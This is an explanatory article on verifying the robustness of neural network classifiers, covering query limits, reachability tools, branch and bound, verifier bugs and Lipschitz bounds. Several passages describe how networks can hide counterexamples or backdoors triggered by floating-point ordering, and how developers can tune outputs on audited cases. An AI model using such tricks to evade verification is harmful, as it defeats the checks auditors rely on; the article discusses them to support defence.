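# Black-box robustness verification of neural networks: Lipschitz guarantees, reachability tools and anytime bounds

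## What does a robustness verifier prove, and what can it learn from queries alone?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, gives each class a score, and chooses the class with the highest score. Robustness verification tries to prove that this choice stays the same under every small change to an input. The field grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network classified correctly until someone changed them very slightly, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice. In an example from Wu, Wicker and colleagues' *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), a change of Euclidean length 0.88, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, switches a traffic-sign network's answer from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight".

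Ordinary testing cannot rule such cases out. Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the input space is effectively infinite, so testing even a large sample leaves all the other points unchecked. They write the property a verifier must prove as an implication: if the input lies in a set X, then the output lies in a set Y. For robustness, X is the perturbation set, which contains all the changed inputs the claim must cover. Y contains every list of scores in which the original class still comes first.

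### Distances, margins and the safe radius

The usual perturbation set is a ball, which contains all inputs within some distance d of the original. Its shape depends on how distance is measured. The L0 distance counts the pixels that differ, regardless of how much each one differs. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. The L-infinity distance is the largest single difference, so an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to 0.1 at once.

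The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A decision is correct if the margin is positive, and robust if the margin stays positive over the whole perturbation set. The verifier therefore has to prove that the minimum margin over that set is above zero. The maximum safe radius is the largest distance from an input within which the decision never changes.

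A toy classifier takes two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and scores class A as 3x₁ and class B as 4x₂. At the input (0.8, 0.25), whose correct class is A, the scores are 2.4 and 1.0, so the margin is 1.4. The decision changes across the line 3x₁ = 4x₂. The nearest point on that line in L2 is (0.632, 0.474), at a distance of 0.28. In L-infinity it is (0.6, 0.45), where each pixel has moved by 0.2. In L0, changing one pixel is enough, since lowering x₁ to 0.3 changes the decision to B. The input's maximum safe radius is therefore 0.28 in L2, 0.2 in L-infinity and zero changed pixels in L0, so a robustness figure means little unless the distance measure is stated.

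For linear classifiers like this one, a formula gives the exact answer. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) use them to distinguish robust models from certifiable ones, meaning models for which someone can compute a safe radius. A linear classifier is always certifiable, but its safe radii are tiny if its margins are small. A network trained with heavily altered images may be very hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it.

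They also warn that a stable decision can be wrong. If the network misclassifies the original input, a proof that its decision never changes nearby shows only that it stays wrong there. Certified robust accuracy, the usual summary figure, therefore counts only the test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a robustness proof at a fixed radius.

So far the claim concerns one input at a time, which is local robustness. "Global robustness" has two meanings. Some papers, including *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018), use it for the average maximum safe radius over a finite test set. Others use it for a property that every input in the domain must have.

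### Attacks bound the radius from above, proofs from below

An attack is a search for an adversarial example. Suppose an attack on the toy classifier finds the point (0.5, 0.5), which scores 1.5 for A and 2.0 for B. That point lies 0.39 from the original in L2, so the maximum safe radius is at most 0.39. This upper bound is valid, but it is above the true radius of 0.28. Wu and colleagues call such bounds loose because a closer adversarial example may exist. A proof gives a lower bound. If a verifier shows that no point within 0.2 changes the decision, the maximum safe radius is at least 0.2, and the two results together place it between 0.2 and 0.39.

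A failed attack gives neither bound. Suppose the attack only darkens both pixels by the same amount t. The margin then rises to 1.4 + t. The search reaches the edge of the allowed range, where x₂ is zero, at an L2 distance of 0.35 without finding anything, although the decision changes at a distance of 0.28 in another direction. Real attacks are far better than this one, but their failures don't give a bound either. Ruan and colleagues argue that, without a formal guarantee, nobody working on adversarial attacks or defences can conclude whether adversarial examples remain, or how close the ones found are to the nearest. Brau and colleagues describe a pattern in which a defence holds up against the known attacks until a stronger or merely better-tuned attack weakens it.

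Proofs tend to understate a network's robustness. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls the radius a verifier returns the "verified safe radius" and notes that most sound verifiers reach only a value below the maximum safe radius. Two verifiers can return 0.1 and 0.2 for the same network and input and both be right, so a low figure may reflect a weak verifier rather than a fragile network.

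Many verifiers only check whether a network is robust within a radius that the user supplies. The standard way to find the largest robust radius with them is binary search, which *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) aims to speed up. For the toy classifier in L2, a call at 0.4 returns a counterexample, one at 0.2 a proof, one at 0.3 a counterexample and one at 0.25 a proof, so four calls narrow the answer to between 0.25 and 0.3. The speed-up is possible because a smaller ball lies inside the larger one, so later calls on smaller balls can reuse whatever the solver has ruled out for the larger ball.

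### Sound, complete, deterministic, probabilistic

A verifier is sound if it never declares a network robust where it is not. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always proves robustness or finds a counterexample. For networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, complete verification is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues recall, and much current work allows "unknown" as an answer to gain speed.

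Guarantees can also be deterministic or probabilistic, a distinction that the undated guide *Verification Taxonomy* treats as one of the main axes of the field. A deterministic guarantee holds for every point of the perturbation set if its assumptions hold. A probabilistic guarantee can be either of two different claims. The first bounds the probability of failure, for example by stating that at most 0.1% of randomly perturbed inputs change the decision. Adversarial examples may well exist under such a bound, and an attacker needs only one. The second covers every point of the perturbation set but holds only with a stated confidence, say 99%, because the method relies on random samples that may be unrepresentative.

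### Who sees only the outputs

How much of this a verifier can deliver depends on what it has access to. In the toy classifier, at the input (0.8, 0.25), the levels look like this:

| Access | What the verifier obtains |
|---|---|
| Labels only | "A" |
| Confidence values | 2.4 for A and 1.0 for B, hence a margin of 1.4 |
| Gradients | The margin rises by 3 per unit of x₁ and falls by 4 per unit of x₂ |
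| Full weights | The formulas 3x₁ and 4x₂ |

Labels alone give the sign of the margin but not its size, so a verifier that sees only labels cannot distinguish a safe decision from one that a tiny change to the input would overturn. Gradients fully describe a linear function, but they describe a real network only near the point where they are computed.

A black-box verifier chooses inputs and sees only the network's outputs, which may be labels or confidence values. A white-box verifier reads the network's weights and structure. Sources draw the line between these categories differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) puts sampling probabilities in an intermediate "grey-box" category, while the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute (2025), counts both labels and confidences as answers to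 a query.

Many people can only query a model. NIST gives the example of someone using a model hosted by a cloud provider. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) considers a user who gets a classifier from a third party and wants to check it on their own kind of data. According to Casper and colleagues, outside auditors of leading AI systems also mostly had only query access as of January 2024. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the weakest form of access to a trained model, but also the minimum an informative audit needs, because it yields evidence about the actual system. Black-box access is also practical because the same procedure works for any architecture.

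### Why a finite set of answers proves nothing about the worst case

One query can refute robustness, if it happens to land on an adversarial example. No finite number of queries can establish it without some further assumption, and the argument is short. Suppose that a verifier has queried N points of the perturbation set and found a positive margin m at each. Pick any point z in the set that it did not query, and let δ be the distance from z to the nearest query. Now define a second margin function:

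g(x) = m(x) − h · max(0, 1 − ‖x − z‖/δ), with h slightly larger than m(z).

The subtracted term makes a cone-shaped dip centred on z. The term is zero at distance δ or more from z, so g equals m at every queried point. But g is negative at z, so the second network is not robust, while the original may be. The verifier receives identical answers from both networks, so it must give them the same verdict.

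Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help, since identical answers lead to identical next queries. Randomness gives only limited help. If the perturbation set contains a million small, non-overlapping balls, a verifier that makes 1,000 random queries can reach at most 1,000 of them in any run, so at least one ball has at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a query. The verifier will miss a dip inside that ball in at least 99.9% of runs. The same difficulty arises when minimising any unknown function. Törn says in his lecture notes, *Global Optimization*, that without additional information there is no way to judge the quality of a solution after a given number of evaluations.

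A small ReLU network can compute the dip in g exactly if distance is measured as the sum of absolute pixel differences. It needs 2n + 1 units for n pixels, or 1,569 for a 28-by-28 image, and anyone could add it to an existing classifier. Nobody expects ordinary training to produce a dip at exactly the spot an auditor missed, but a verifier that assumes good behaviour between its queries assumes most of what it is meant to prove. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors and adversarial inputs. They add that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on the tested cases and leave the underlying flaw in place.

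Ashtiani and colleagues study a certifier that sees only labels and must estimate how often a classifier errs or has a differently labelled point nearby. They show that the assumptions it needs depend on the perturbation set and the type of classifier. Suppose the classifier is known to divide the plane in two with a straight line. If the perturbation set is a diamond, five queries per input are enough, one at the centre and one at each corner, because a line cannot cut the diamond without separating off a corner. If the perturbation set is a disc, no finite number of queries is enough for a deterministic certifier, because a line can cut off a sliver that contains none of the queried points. (They leave randomised certifiers to future work.) Certification becomes possible again if the certifier may confuse radius 1 with radius 1 + γ. A polygon then fits between the two circles, and querying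 its corners is enough. The number of corners grows as 1/√γ, so a hundredfold smaller tolerance requires ten times as many queries. Even with this tolerance, certification fails for classifiers that give one label at a single point and the other label everywhere else, because the exceptional point can always be one that the certifier did not query.

A straight line is too strong an assumption for a neural network, but the formula for g suggests a weaker one. A dip that falls from m(z) to below zero within a distance δ must have an average slope steeper than m(z)/δ. Suppose that the margin equals 1 at eleven evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. A hidden dip halfway between two of them must fall within a distance of 0.05, so its average slope must exceed 20. With 101 points, it must exceed 200. If the verifier knows that the margin never changes by more than 10 per unit of distance, the eleven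 queries already rule out the dip, and the margin stays at 0.5 or above throughout. Such a limit on the rate of change is a Lipschitz constant, and Wu and colleagues show that under Lipschitz continuity a finite grid of inputs is enough to approximate the maximum safe radius with a bounded error. Queries alone cannot supply this limit, because g also has a Lipschitz constant, only a larger one. A verifier without a known limit can still draw random samples and bound how often a perturbed input changes the decision, but any such bound above zero leaves room for a narrow enough dip.

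## How do reachability tools that read the weights bound a network's outputs?

A network's weights determine its output at every input, while queries reveal it only at the queried points. A white-box verifier uses the weights to enclose the reachable range, the interval between the lowest and highest values that a chosen output takes on the perturbation set. If that output is the margin and the whole interval lies above zero, the decision is robust. Exact ranges take a lot of computation, so many verifiers compute a wider interval that is certain to contain the exact one. This method is sound, because the margin cannot be negative if the wider interval lies above zero. It is incomplete, because an interval that reaches below zero can mean either that the network has a counterexample or that the interval is too wide. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound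 Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) calls the second case a false alarm.

### Intervals

A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each free to vary between −1 and 1. Its two hidden units compute

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + 2x₂.

The ReLUs turn these into h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂). The output is the margin

y = h₁ − h₂ + 2.

Interval propagation carries a lower and an upper bound through the network one operation at a time. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −3 and 3, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 3. The lower bound on the margin is then 0 − 3 + 2 = −1 and the upper bound is 3 − 0 + 2 = 5. These bounds do not rule out a negative margin, so they do not prove robustness.

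The true range is [0.5, 3.5], so the network is robust. A margin of −1 would need h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 3 at the same input, but h₂ reaches 3 only at (1, 1), where h₁ is also 3. The true minimum of 0.5 occurs at (−0.5, 1), where z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1.5. Interval propagation misses this because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. This loss of precision compounds with depth. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) warn in *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* that the error from approximating ReLUs can accumulate exponentially.

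### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope preserves each quantity's dependence on the inputs by representing it as a centre plus multiples of shared terms that each lie between −1 and 1. In the example, x₁ and x₂ can serve as the shared terms, and the formulas for z₁ and z₂ already have this form. Linear layers only scale and add these expressions, so they lose no precision.

The difficulty lies in unstable ReLUs, whose input can be positive or negative. (A stable ReLU either passes its input through or always gives zero, and both are linear.) For an unstable ReLU with input between l and u, the usual zonotope encloses the bent graph in a strip between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). Here that slope is ½, and h lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1.5. The position inside the strip becomes a new term e between −1 and 1, so h₁ = z₁/2 + 0.75 + 0.75e₁, and likewise for h₂. Substituting gives

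y = 2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 0.75e₁ − 0.75e₂,

which lies between −0.5 and 4.5. Part of what h₁ and h₂ have in common has cancelled, and the interval is narrower at both ends.

The strip still includes impossible values. At z = −3, for example, it lets h fall to −1.5, although a ReLU never gives a negative output. A star set can exclude such values because it adds linear constraints. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, the paper on the latest version of the Neural Network Verification tool, define a star set as all points

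x = c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ, with Pa ≤ q.

Here c is the centre, the vectors v are directions of variation, and the inequalities Pa ≤ q limit the allowed combinations of the coefficients a. A zonotope is the special case in which the only constraint is that each coefficient lies between −1 and 1.

A verifier that can use linear constraints can enclose an unstable ReLU in a triangle, given in the example by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ (z + 3)/2. No smaller convex region contains the whole graph. The lowest margin under these constraints is −0.25, again at (−0.5, 1), where the triangle includes h₂ = 2.25 although the real value is 1.5. Finding this minimum requires solving a linear program, a minimisation under linear constraints, which takes more computation than adding up the terms of a zonotope.

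Star sets can also give the exact range. Yang and colleagues describe the general procedure, but with sets stored in a different geometric form. At each unstable ReLU, the tool cuts the set along z = 0, leaves the positive part unchanged and flattens the negative part onto h = 0. In the example this leaves four pieces, one for each combination of signs, and their outputs together fill exactly [0.5, 3.5]. But every unstable ReLU can double the number of pieces, so thirty unstable ReLUs may produce a billion pieces. The method of Yang and colleagues can also use the exact pieces to trace an unsafe part of the output back to the inputs that cause it.

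### Linear relaxation

CROWN, a method from 2018, obtains bounds of similar quality without solving linear programs. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line below it or above it and works backwards from the output until only the inputs remain. A lower bound on y needs a line above h₂, which enters with a minus sign, and a line below h₁. The line above h₂ is the top of the triangle, (z₂ + 3)/2. For h₁, any line αz₁ with α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. Substituting both gives

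y ≥ 0.5 + (2α − 0.5)x₁ + (α − 1)x₂.

The lowest value of the right-hand side over the box is 0.5 − |2α − 0.5| − |α − 1|. With α = 0 or α = 1, this is −1, no better than interval propagation. With α = ½, the slope of the zonotope's strip, it is −0.5. The best choice is α = ¼, which gives −0.25, the same bound as the star set.

CROWN's successor α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, according to the tool descriptions in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It tunes the slopes for the intermediate and final layers together. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can stop the search at any time and keep the best bound found so far.

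### Exact encodings

None of these enclosures reaches the true minimum of 0.5. The first complete methods described the network exactly and used a solver to search for a counterexample, instead of using enclosures. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) divides these methods into two groups by type of solver.

One group of tools uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which searches for values that satisfy a logical combination of arithmetic constraints. The best known is Reluplex, published by Katz and colleagues in 2017. It represents each ReLU, with input z and output h, as the statement "either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z < 0 and h = 0". Reluplex first treats z and h as separate variables and solves only the linear constraints. It then repairs the pairs that violate the ReLU relation, one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only if repairs keep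 failing. Katz and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 hidden units each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original running times for checking properties of these networks ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

The other group uses mixed-integer programming, in which some variables may only take whole values. Each unstable ReLU gets a switch s that is either 0 or 1. With the range from −3 to 3 in the example, the constraints are

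h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z + 3(1 − s), h ≤ 3s.

The constraints force h = z when s = 1, and force h = 0 and z ≤ 0 when s = 0. If the solver temporarily lets s take any value between 0 and 1, h can reach at most (z + 3)/2, the top edge of the triangle. A mixed-integer solver therefore starts from the star set's bound and improves on it by fixing switches at 0 or 1.

Bounds that are quick to compute make these encodings much smaller, because a stable ReLU needs no switch. Szász and colleagues note that some solver-based methods compute such bounds first for this reason. Even so, the number of sign combinations grows exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs.

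### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers now do the splitting themselves, using branch and bound. They start with a fast enclosure of the whole problem. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the verifier runs the real network on the input with the lowest margin in the relaxed problem. If the real margin there is negative, the input is a counterexample. If it is positive, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into a branch with z ≥ 0 and a branch with z ≤ 0. That ReLU is now linear in both branches, so each enclosure becomes tighter.

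Which ReLU the verifier splits on matters even with two units. A single split on z₂ completes the proof, because the margin y is positive in both branches. In the branch z₂ ≥ 0, h₂ equals z₂, and the slope α = ½ for h₁ gives y ≥ 2 − 1.5x₂, which is at least 0.5. In the other branch, h₂ is zero and y is at least 2.

Splitting on z₁ takes longer. In the branch z₁ ≤ 0, h₁ is zero and h₂ is at most 1.5, so the margin is at least 0.5. In the branch z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ still ranges from −1.5 to 3, and its relaxation gives y ≥ 1 + (4x₁ − x₂)/3. The minimum of this expression over the whole box is −0.67, but it occurs outside the branch, where z₁ is negative. β-CROWN deals with this by subtracting a multiple of z₁. The bound stays valid because z₁ is never negative in this branch, so the subtraction can only lower the expression there. Subtracting ⅔z₁ leaves 1 − x₂, which raises the minimum over the box to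 0. That is still not positive, so the verifier has to split this branch again on z₂.

The slower route shows why branch and bound yields anytime bounds:

| Stage | Lower bound on the minimum margin | Lowest margin found so far |
|---|---|---|
| Whole box | −0.25 | 1, at (0, 1) |
| After splitting on z₁ | 0 | 0.5, at (−0.5, 1) |
| After also splitting the branch z₁ ≥ 0 on z₂ | 0.5 | 0.5, at (−0.5, 1) |

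The lower bound on the minimum margin is the lowest bound of any branch, because the worst input must lie in one of the branches. This bound never falls if each new branch keeps its parent's bound whenever its own is lower. The margin at any input the verifier tries is an upper bound on the minimum, and the lowest of these upper bounds never rises. Stopping after the first split would show that the minimum margin lies between 0 and 0.5. These bounds apply to a fixed perturbation set, so finding the maximum safe radius still takes a binary search. A verifier built to return only a yes or no bounds the minimum less tightly, because it drops a branch as soon as that branch's lower bound is positive.

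Zhang and colleagues argue that the procedure is sound if the enclosure is sound and the branches cover every case. It is also complete because a network has finitely many ReLUs, and once every ReLU has a fixed sign within a branch, the network is linear there and no false alarms remain. Fixing every sign may take 2ᴷ branches when K ReLUs are unstable.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, describes how a verifier can split the input box instead of the ReLUs. This works for any activation function because relaxations tighten as boxes shrink. It suits networks with few inputs, since halving the range of each input doubles the number of boxes. Five inputs give 32 boxes, while the pixels of a 28-by-28 image would give 2⁷⁸⁴.

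### Which branch comes first

The basic algorithm handles branches in the order in which it created them. Two papers from 2025 look for a better order. The tool Oliva, from Zhang and colleagues, gives each open branch a score for how likely it is to contain a counterexample:

λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min.

The first term grows with the number of splits made so far. A branch that still can't be proved safe after many splits is more likely to contain a real counterexample, because each split leaves less approximation error that could explain the failure. In the second term, p is the branch's lower bound, which is negative, and p_min scales it to a fraction, so a more negative bound gives a higher score. The two terms have equal weight in the experiments. In the paper's small example, the first split leaves branches with bounds of −2 and −1.8. Oliva expands the one at −2 and finds a counterexample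 there, which avoids two calls to the bounding method.

One version of Oliva is greedy and always picks the branch with the highest score. Another, based on simulated annealing, often picks branches at random early on and follows the score more strictly as the run continues. Zhang and colleagues ran both on 690 robustness problems over five image networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Their figures add up to a total of 539 problems solved by the greedy version, 510 by the annealing version and 276 by the same verifier with the basic order.

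They also list 307 solved problems for α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN with branch and bound, but that comparison is not very informative because all tools ran on an eight-core processor, while α,β-CROWN is designed to rely on graphics processors. The comparison with the basic order is more informative, because both methods used the same bounds and the same rule for choosing ReLUs. Oliva's median speed-up over the basic order was about 2.2, far below the headline figure of 80, and on the worst problem Oliva was about fifty times slower. The gains are greatest when a counterexample exists. For a robust network, the verifier must close every branch anyway, so the order can save little time.

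*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) instead orders branches using Monte Carlo tree search, which alternates between promising branches and neglected ones. Its evaluation covers 552 problems. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with their annealing version on 34 problems that have counterexamples. On the harder problems, tree search often found no counterexample where repeated annealing runs with different random seeds did, although several attempts have a better chance of success than one. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales that entered the 2026 competition, draws on both lines of work.

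The order in which the verifier processes branches also affects the anytime lower bound. That bound equals the lowest bound of any branch, so it cannot rise until the verifier works on that branch. With a first-come, first-served queue, it may stay the same for a long time while other branches improve. Processing the branch with the lowest bound first avoids this delay, and Oliva's second term favours the same order.

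### NNV3 and α,β-CROWN

NNV3, which runs in MATLAB, computes reachable sets layer by layer. It handles fully connected, convolutional, pooling and batch-normalisation layers, and activations such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. It also handles recurrent networks, image segmentation networks and neural differential equations. The 2026 version adds graph networks and three-dimensional convolutions for video and medical scans. It does not yet support autoregressive models or attention, the central operation of Transformers.

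Its set representations include polyhedra and zonotopes, but most of the new features are variants of the star set. For a video, the centre c is the original clip and each vector v is one way the clip may change. With this representation, Tumlin and colleagues proved robustness for seven of ten four-frame videos of digits at L-infinity radii up to 3/255. The other three stayed undecided because the enclosure was too loose. Other variants let a graph's features or the network's own weights vary.

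The user chooses how much precision to pay for. The exact mode splits sets at unstable ReLUs, the approximate mode encloses them, and the relaxed modes accept still looser ranges to save time. Tumlin and colleagues ran these modes on 20 instances of one ACAS Xu property, with a limit of 15 minutes each, alongside the interval bounds of a commercial MathWorks library:

| Method | Proved | Counterexample | Unknown | Timed out | Mean time |
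|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (MathWorks) | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0 | 0.06 s |
| NNV3, relaxed star | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0.30 s |
| NNV3, approximate star | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.69 s |
| NNV3, exact star | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 58.23 s |

Intervals proved none of the properties, and the approximate star proved half of them in under a second on average. The exact mode left cases undecided only when it ran out of time, but it proved fewer properties than the approximate mode within the time limit. In the competition, the NNV team therefore first searches for counterexamples by simulation, then tries the loose enclosures, and uses the exact analysis only if they fail. When a property is false, the exact analysis can return the complete set of inputs that violate it. A separate mode estimates the reachable set from random samples, so its results are probabilistic.

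α,β-CROWN bounds the property directly instead of building a reachable set for every layer. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026), which applies it to AI-controlled systems, lists what it needs: a function, a box of inputs, a candidate set for the outputs, and a time limit. The answer is "true", "false" or "unknown". A box fits the L-infinity distance, and a star set can also describe other regions with flat sides.

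According to its developers, α,β-CROWN supports convolutional, pooling and recurrent layers, residual connections and Transformers, as well as trigonometric functions and the usual activations. The tool tightens the bounds worked out above with cutting planes, which are linear constraints that exclude parts of the relaxation no real input can reach. It can also split on nonlinearities other than ReLU and, for smaller networks, pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver. Its speed comes largely from doing the same arithmetic for many branches at once. According to the control tutorial, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of sub-boxes simultaneously. The tool won both tracks of the 2026 competition.

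### Bugs in verifiers

Even when a verifier's algorithm has been proven sound, the program that implements it may still contain mistakes. Ordinary benchmarks are poor at exposing them because nobody knows the right answer for the hard instances, so if a verifier wrongly declares a network robust, the error stays hidden until someone finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition's vision Transformer benchmark leaves out most images for which an attack succeeds, so it may fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

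*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on instances with a known answer. It trains networks to misclassify chosen points while classifying most other inputs correctly and robustly, so that ordinary attacks miss the planted errors. These trained networks are similar to the one with the cone-shaped dip in the previous section. The benchmark has 26 networks, including convolutional networks and vision Transformers, with 206 hidden counterexamples, and verifier developers need not know where they are. A verifier is wrong if it declares a network robust on a perturbation set that contains one of these counterexamples. The benchmark exposed bugs in three established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. A verifier that passes may still have bugs.

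The 2026 competition included a version of this benchmark and 100 networks that encode logical formulas with known answers. Across the main track's 3,373 instances, Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for the star-set tool nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. The tool Agate has 955, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, has none. That is a good result, but the organisers had no independent answer for most instances and reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

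Rounding complicates even that check. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification within a fixed tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output satisfies it only to within 0.0001, the tool still receives its points, but its answer no longer overturns another tool's proof.

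### Deployed networks

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a verifier's arithmetic contains rounding errors. The standard remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers, for instance, claim that their verifier is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. Solver-based methods are more likely to give unsound results because solvers may use heuristics that break soundness, as Szász and colleagues note.

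Careful rounding keeps the bounds valid for the ideal network, which computes with exact real numbers. Szász and colleagues call this theoretical soundness. They prove that it does not imply practical soundness, which requires the bounds to contain the outputs of the deployed network, including the effects of its own rounding.

In their simplest example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 in double precision because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A verifier that uses the second order obtains the interval [1, 1], which is correct for real numbers but does not contain the 0 that a deployed network might produce. The result also depends on the precision, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double. Verifying with exact arithmetic does not help, because the deployed network does not use it. Matching the network's precision does not always help either, because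 parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

An attacker can exploit this by using such a sum as a switch inside a network. The network behaves normally when the sum gives 1 and swaps its classes when it gives 0. The trigger is the computing environment, so no search over inputs in the wrong environment can find it. Szász and colleagues built networks that respond to the order or the precision of the operations and ran several well-known verifiers on them, all of which failed to bound the deployed behaviour.

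The danger is smaller for an honestly trained network. Ordinary rounding differences are tiny, so a proved margin well above them should still hold in deployment. A margin close to zero may not hold, and Szász and colleagues cite work from 2025 that created adversarial inputs just by reordering operations. The danger is greatest when an untrusted supplier provides the weights and knows where they will run.

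NNV3 can let the weights vary within intervals, which covers the error from storing them with fewer bits. In a test on 100 images of digits, where one layer's weights could vary by as much as 8-bit rounding would change them, NNV3 proved 69 classifications safe, while an earlier method proved 13. Letting the weights vary does not cover fixed-point arithmetic, the whole-number calculation that many compressed networks use. Szász and colleagues consider fixed-point arithmetic a promising route to practical soundness because its rounding errors have known limits.

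A black-box verifier avoids part of the problem because it can query the deployed network, whose outputs already include all rounding. Its results still hold only for the environment in which it ran the queries.

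## How does a Lipschitz constant turn a few queries into a proof?

With a Lipschitz constant K, a query at one input also limits the network's outputs at all nearby inputs. Suppose that one pixel x may take any value between a and b while the rest of the image stays fixed, and let w(x) be the margin. After a query at y, the verifier knows that every other x satisfies

w(x) ≥ w(y) − K|x − y|.

Piyavskii and Shubert each published a method in 1972 for computing a guaranteed minimum from such inequalities. They intended it for functions whose formula is unknown, not for neural networks. In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska turned the method into a verifier called DeepGO.

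### The saw-tooth bound

Plotted against x, the right-hand side of the inequality is a tent. Its peak is at the queried point and its sides fall away with slope K. The margin lies on or above every tent, so it also lies on or above the highest of them:

H(x) = max over all queried y of w(y) − K|x − y|.

The graph of H looks like the edge of a saw. Between two neighbouring queries y₁ < y₂, a side of the left tent meets a side of the right tent at

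x = (y₁ + y₂)/2 − (w(y₂) − w(y₁))/(2K),

and the height of the meeting point is

z = (w(y₁) + w(y₂))/2 − K(y₂ − y₁)/2.

The margin cannot be lower than z anywhere in this gap. The smallest z over all gaps is therefore a lower bound on the minimum margin. As in branch and bound, the smallest margin found so far is an upper bound. The method queries both ends of the interval, then repeatedly queries the lowest point of H until the two bounds are within a chosen tolerance ε.

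Take K = 4 and a pixel that runs from 0 to 1, with w(0) = 1.0 and w(1) = 1.4. Both margins are positive, but the tents meet at x = 0.45 at a height of −0.8, so a counterexample could still exist around there. The third query goes to 0.45. Suppose that it returns 0.9. The lowest points of the two new gaps are

(1.0 + 0.9)/2 − 4 × 0.45/2 = 0.05 and (0.9 + 1.4)/2 − 4 × 0.55/2 = 0.05.

The lower bound has risen from −0.8 to 0.05, so three queries prove that the margin is positive for every value of the pixel. The minimum margin could still be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.9, but robustness only requires it to be positive.

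The two low points are equal because both always lie halfway between the old low point and the new value, here (−0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.05. The third query therefore had to return more than 0.8 to complete the proof. If it had returned 0.7, the lower bound would be −0.05, and the verifier would need at least one more query in each gap.

The calculation treats the returned values as exact. If an online service rounds its scores so that each margin may be off by 0.05, the true saw-tooth may lie 0.05 lower, in which case the lower bound is exactly 0 and the proof fails. Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020), in *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization*, show that the method still works when the errors have a known bound that is small compared with ε. For random noise, they repeat each query and average the results, and the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

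### Why the bounds meet

Neither bound can get worse, because a new tent can only raise H and a new query can only lower the smallest margin found. That alone does not guarantee that they meet. Ruan and colleagues argue that the lower bound converges to the true minimum because it rises with every query and never exceeds that minimum, but these two properties don't guarantee convergence to the minimum. For example, the sequence −1, −1/2, −1/3 and so on always rises and never exceeds 0.5, but it converges to 0.

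The premise is also false in the worked example. The two low points tie at 0.05, so a fourth query raises only one of them and leaves the lower bound unchanged. For the upper bound, the proof assumes that the queries eventually fill the whole interval, but they need not. The margin at x = 0 is 1.0, so H is above 0.9 everywhere within 0.025 of that point. The lowest point of H is never above the minimum margin, which is at most 0.9, so the method never queries that stretch again.

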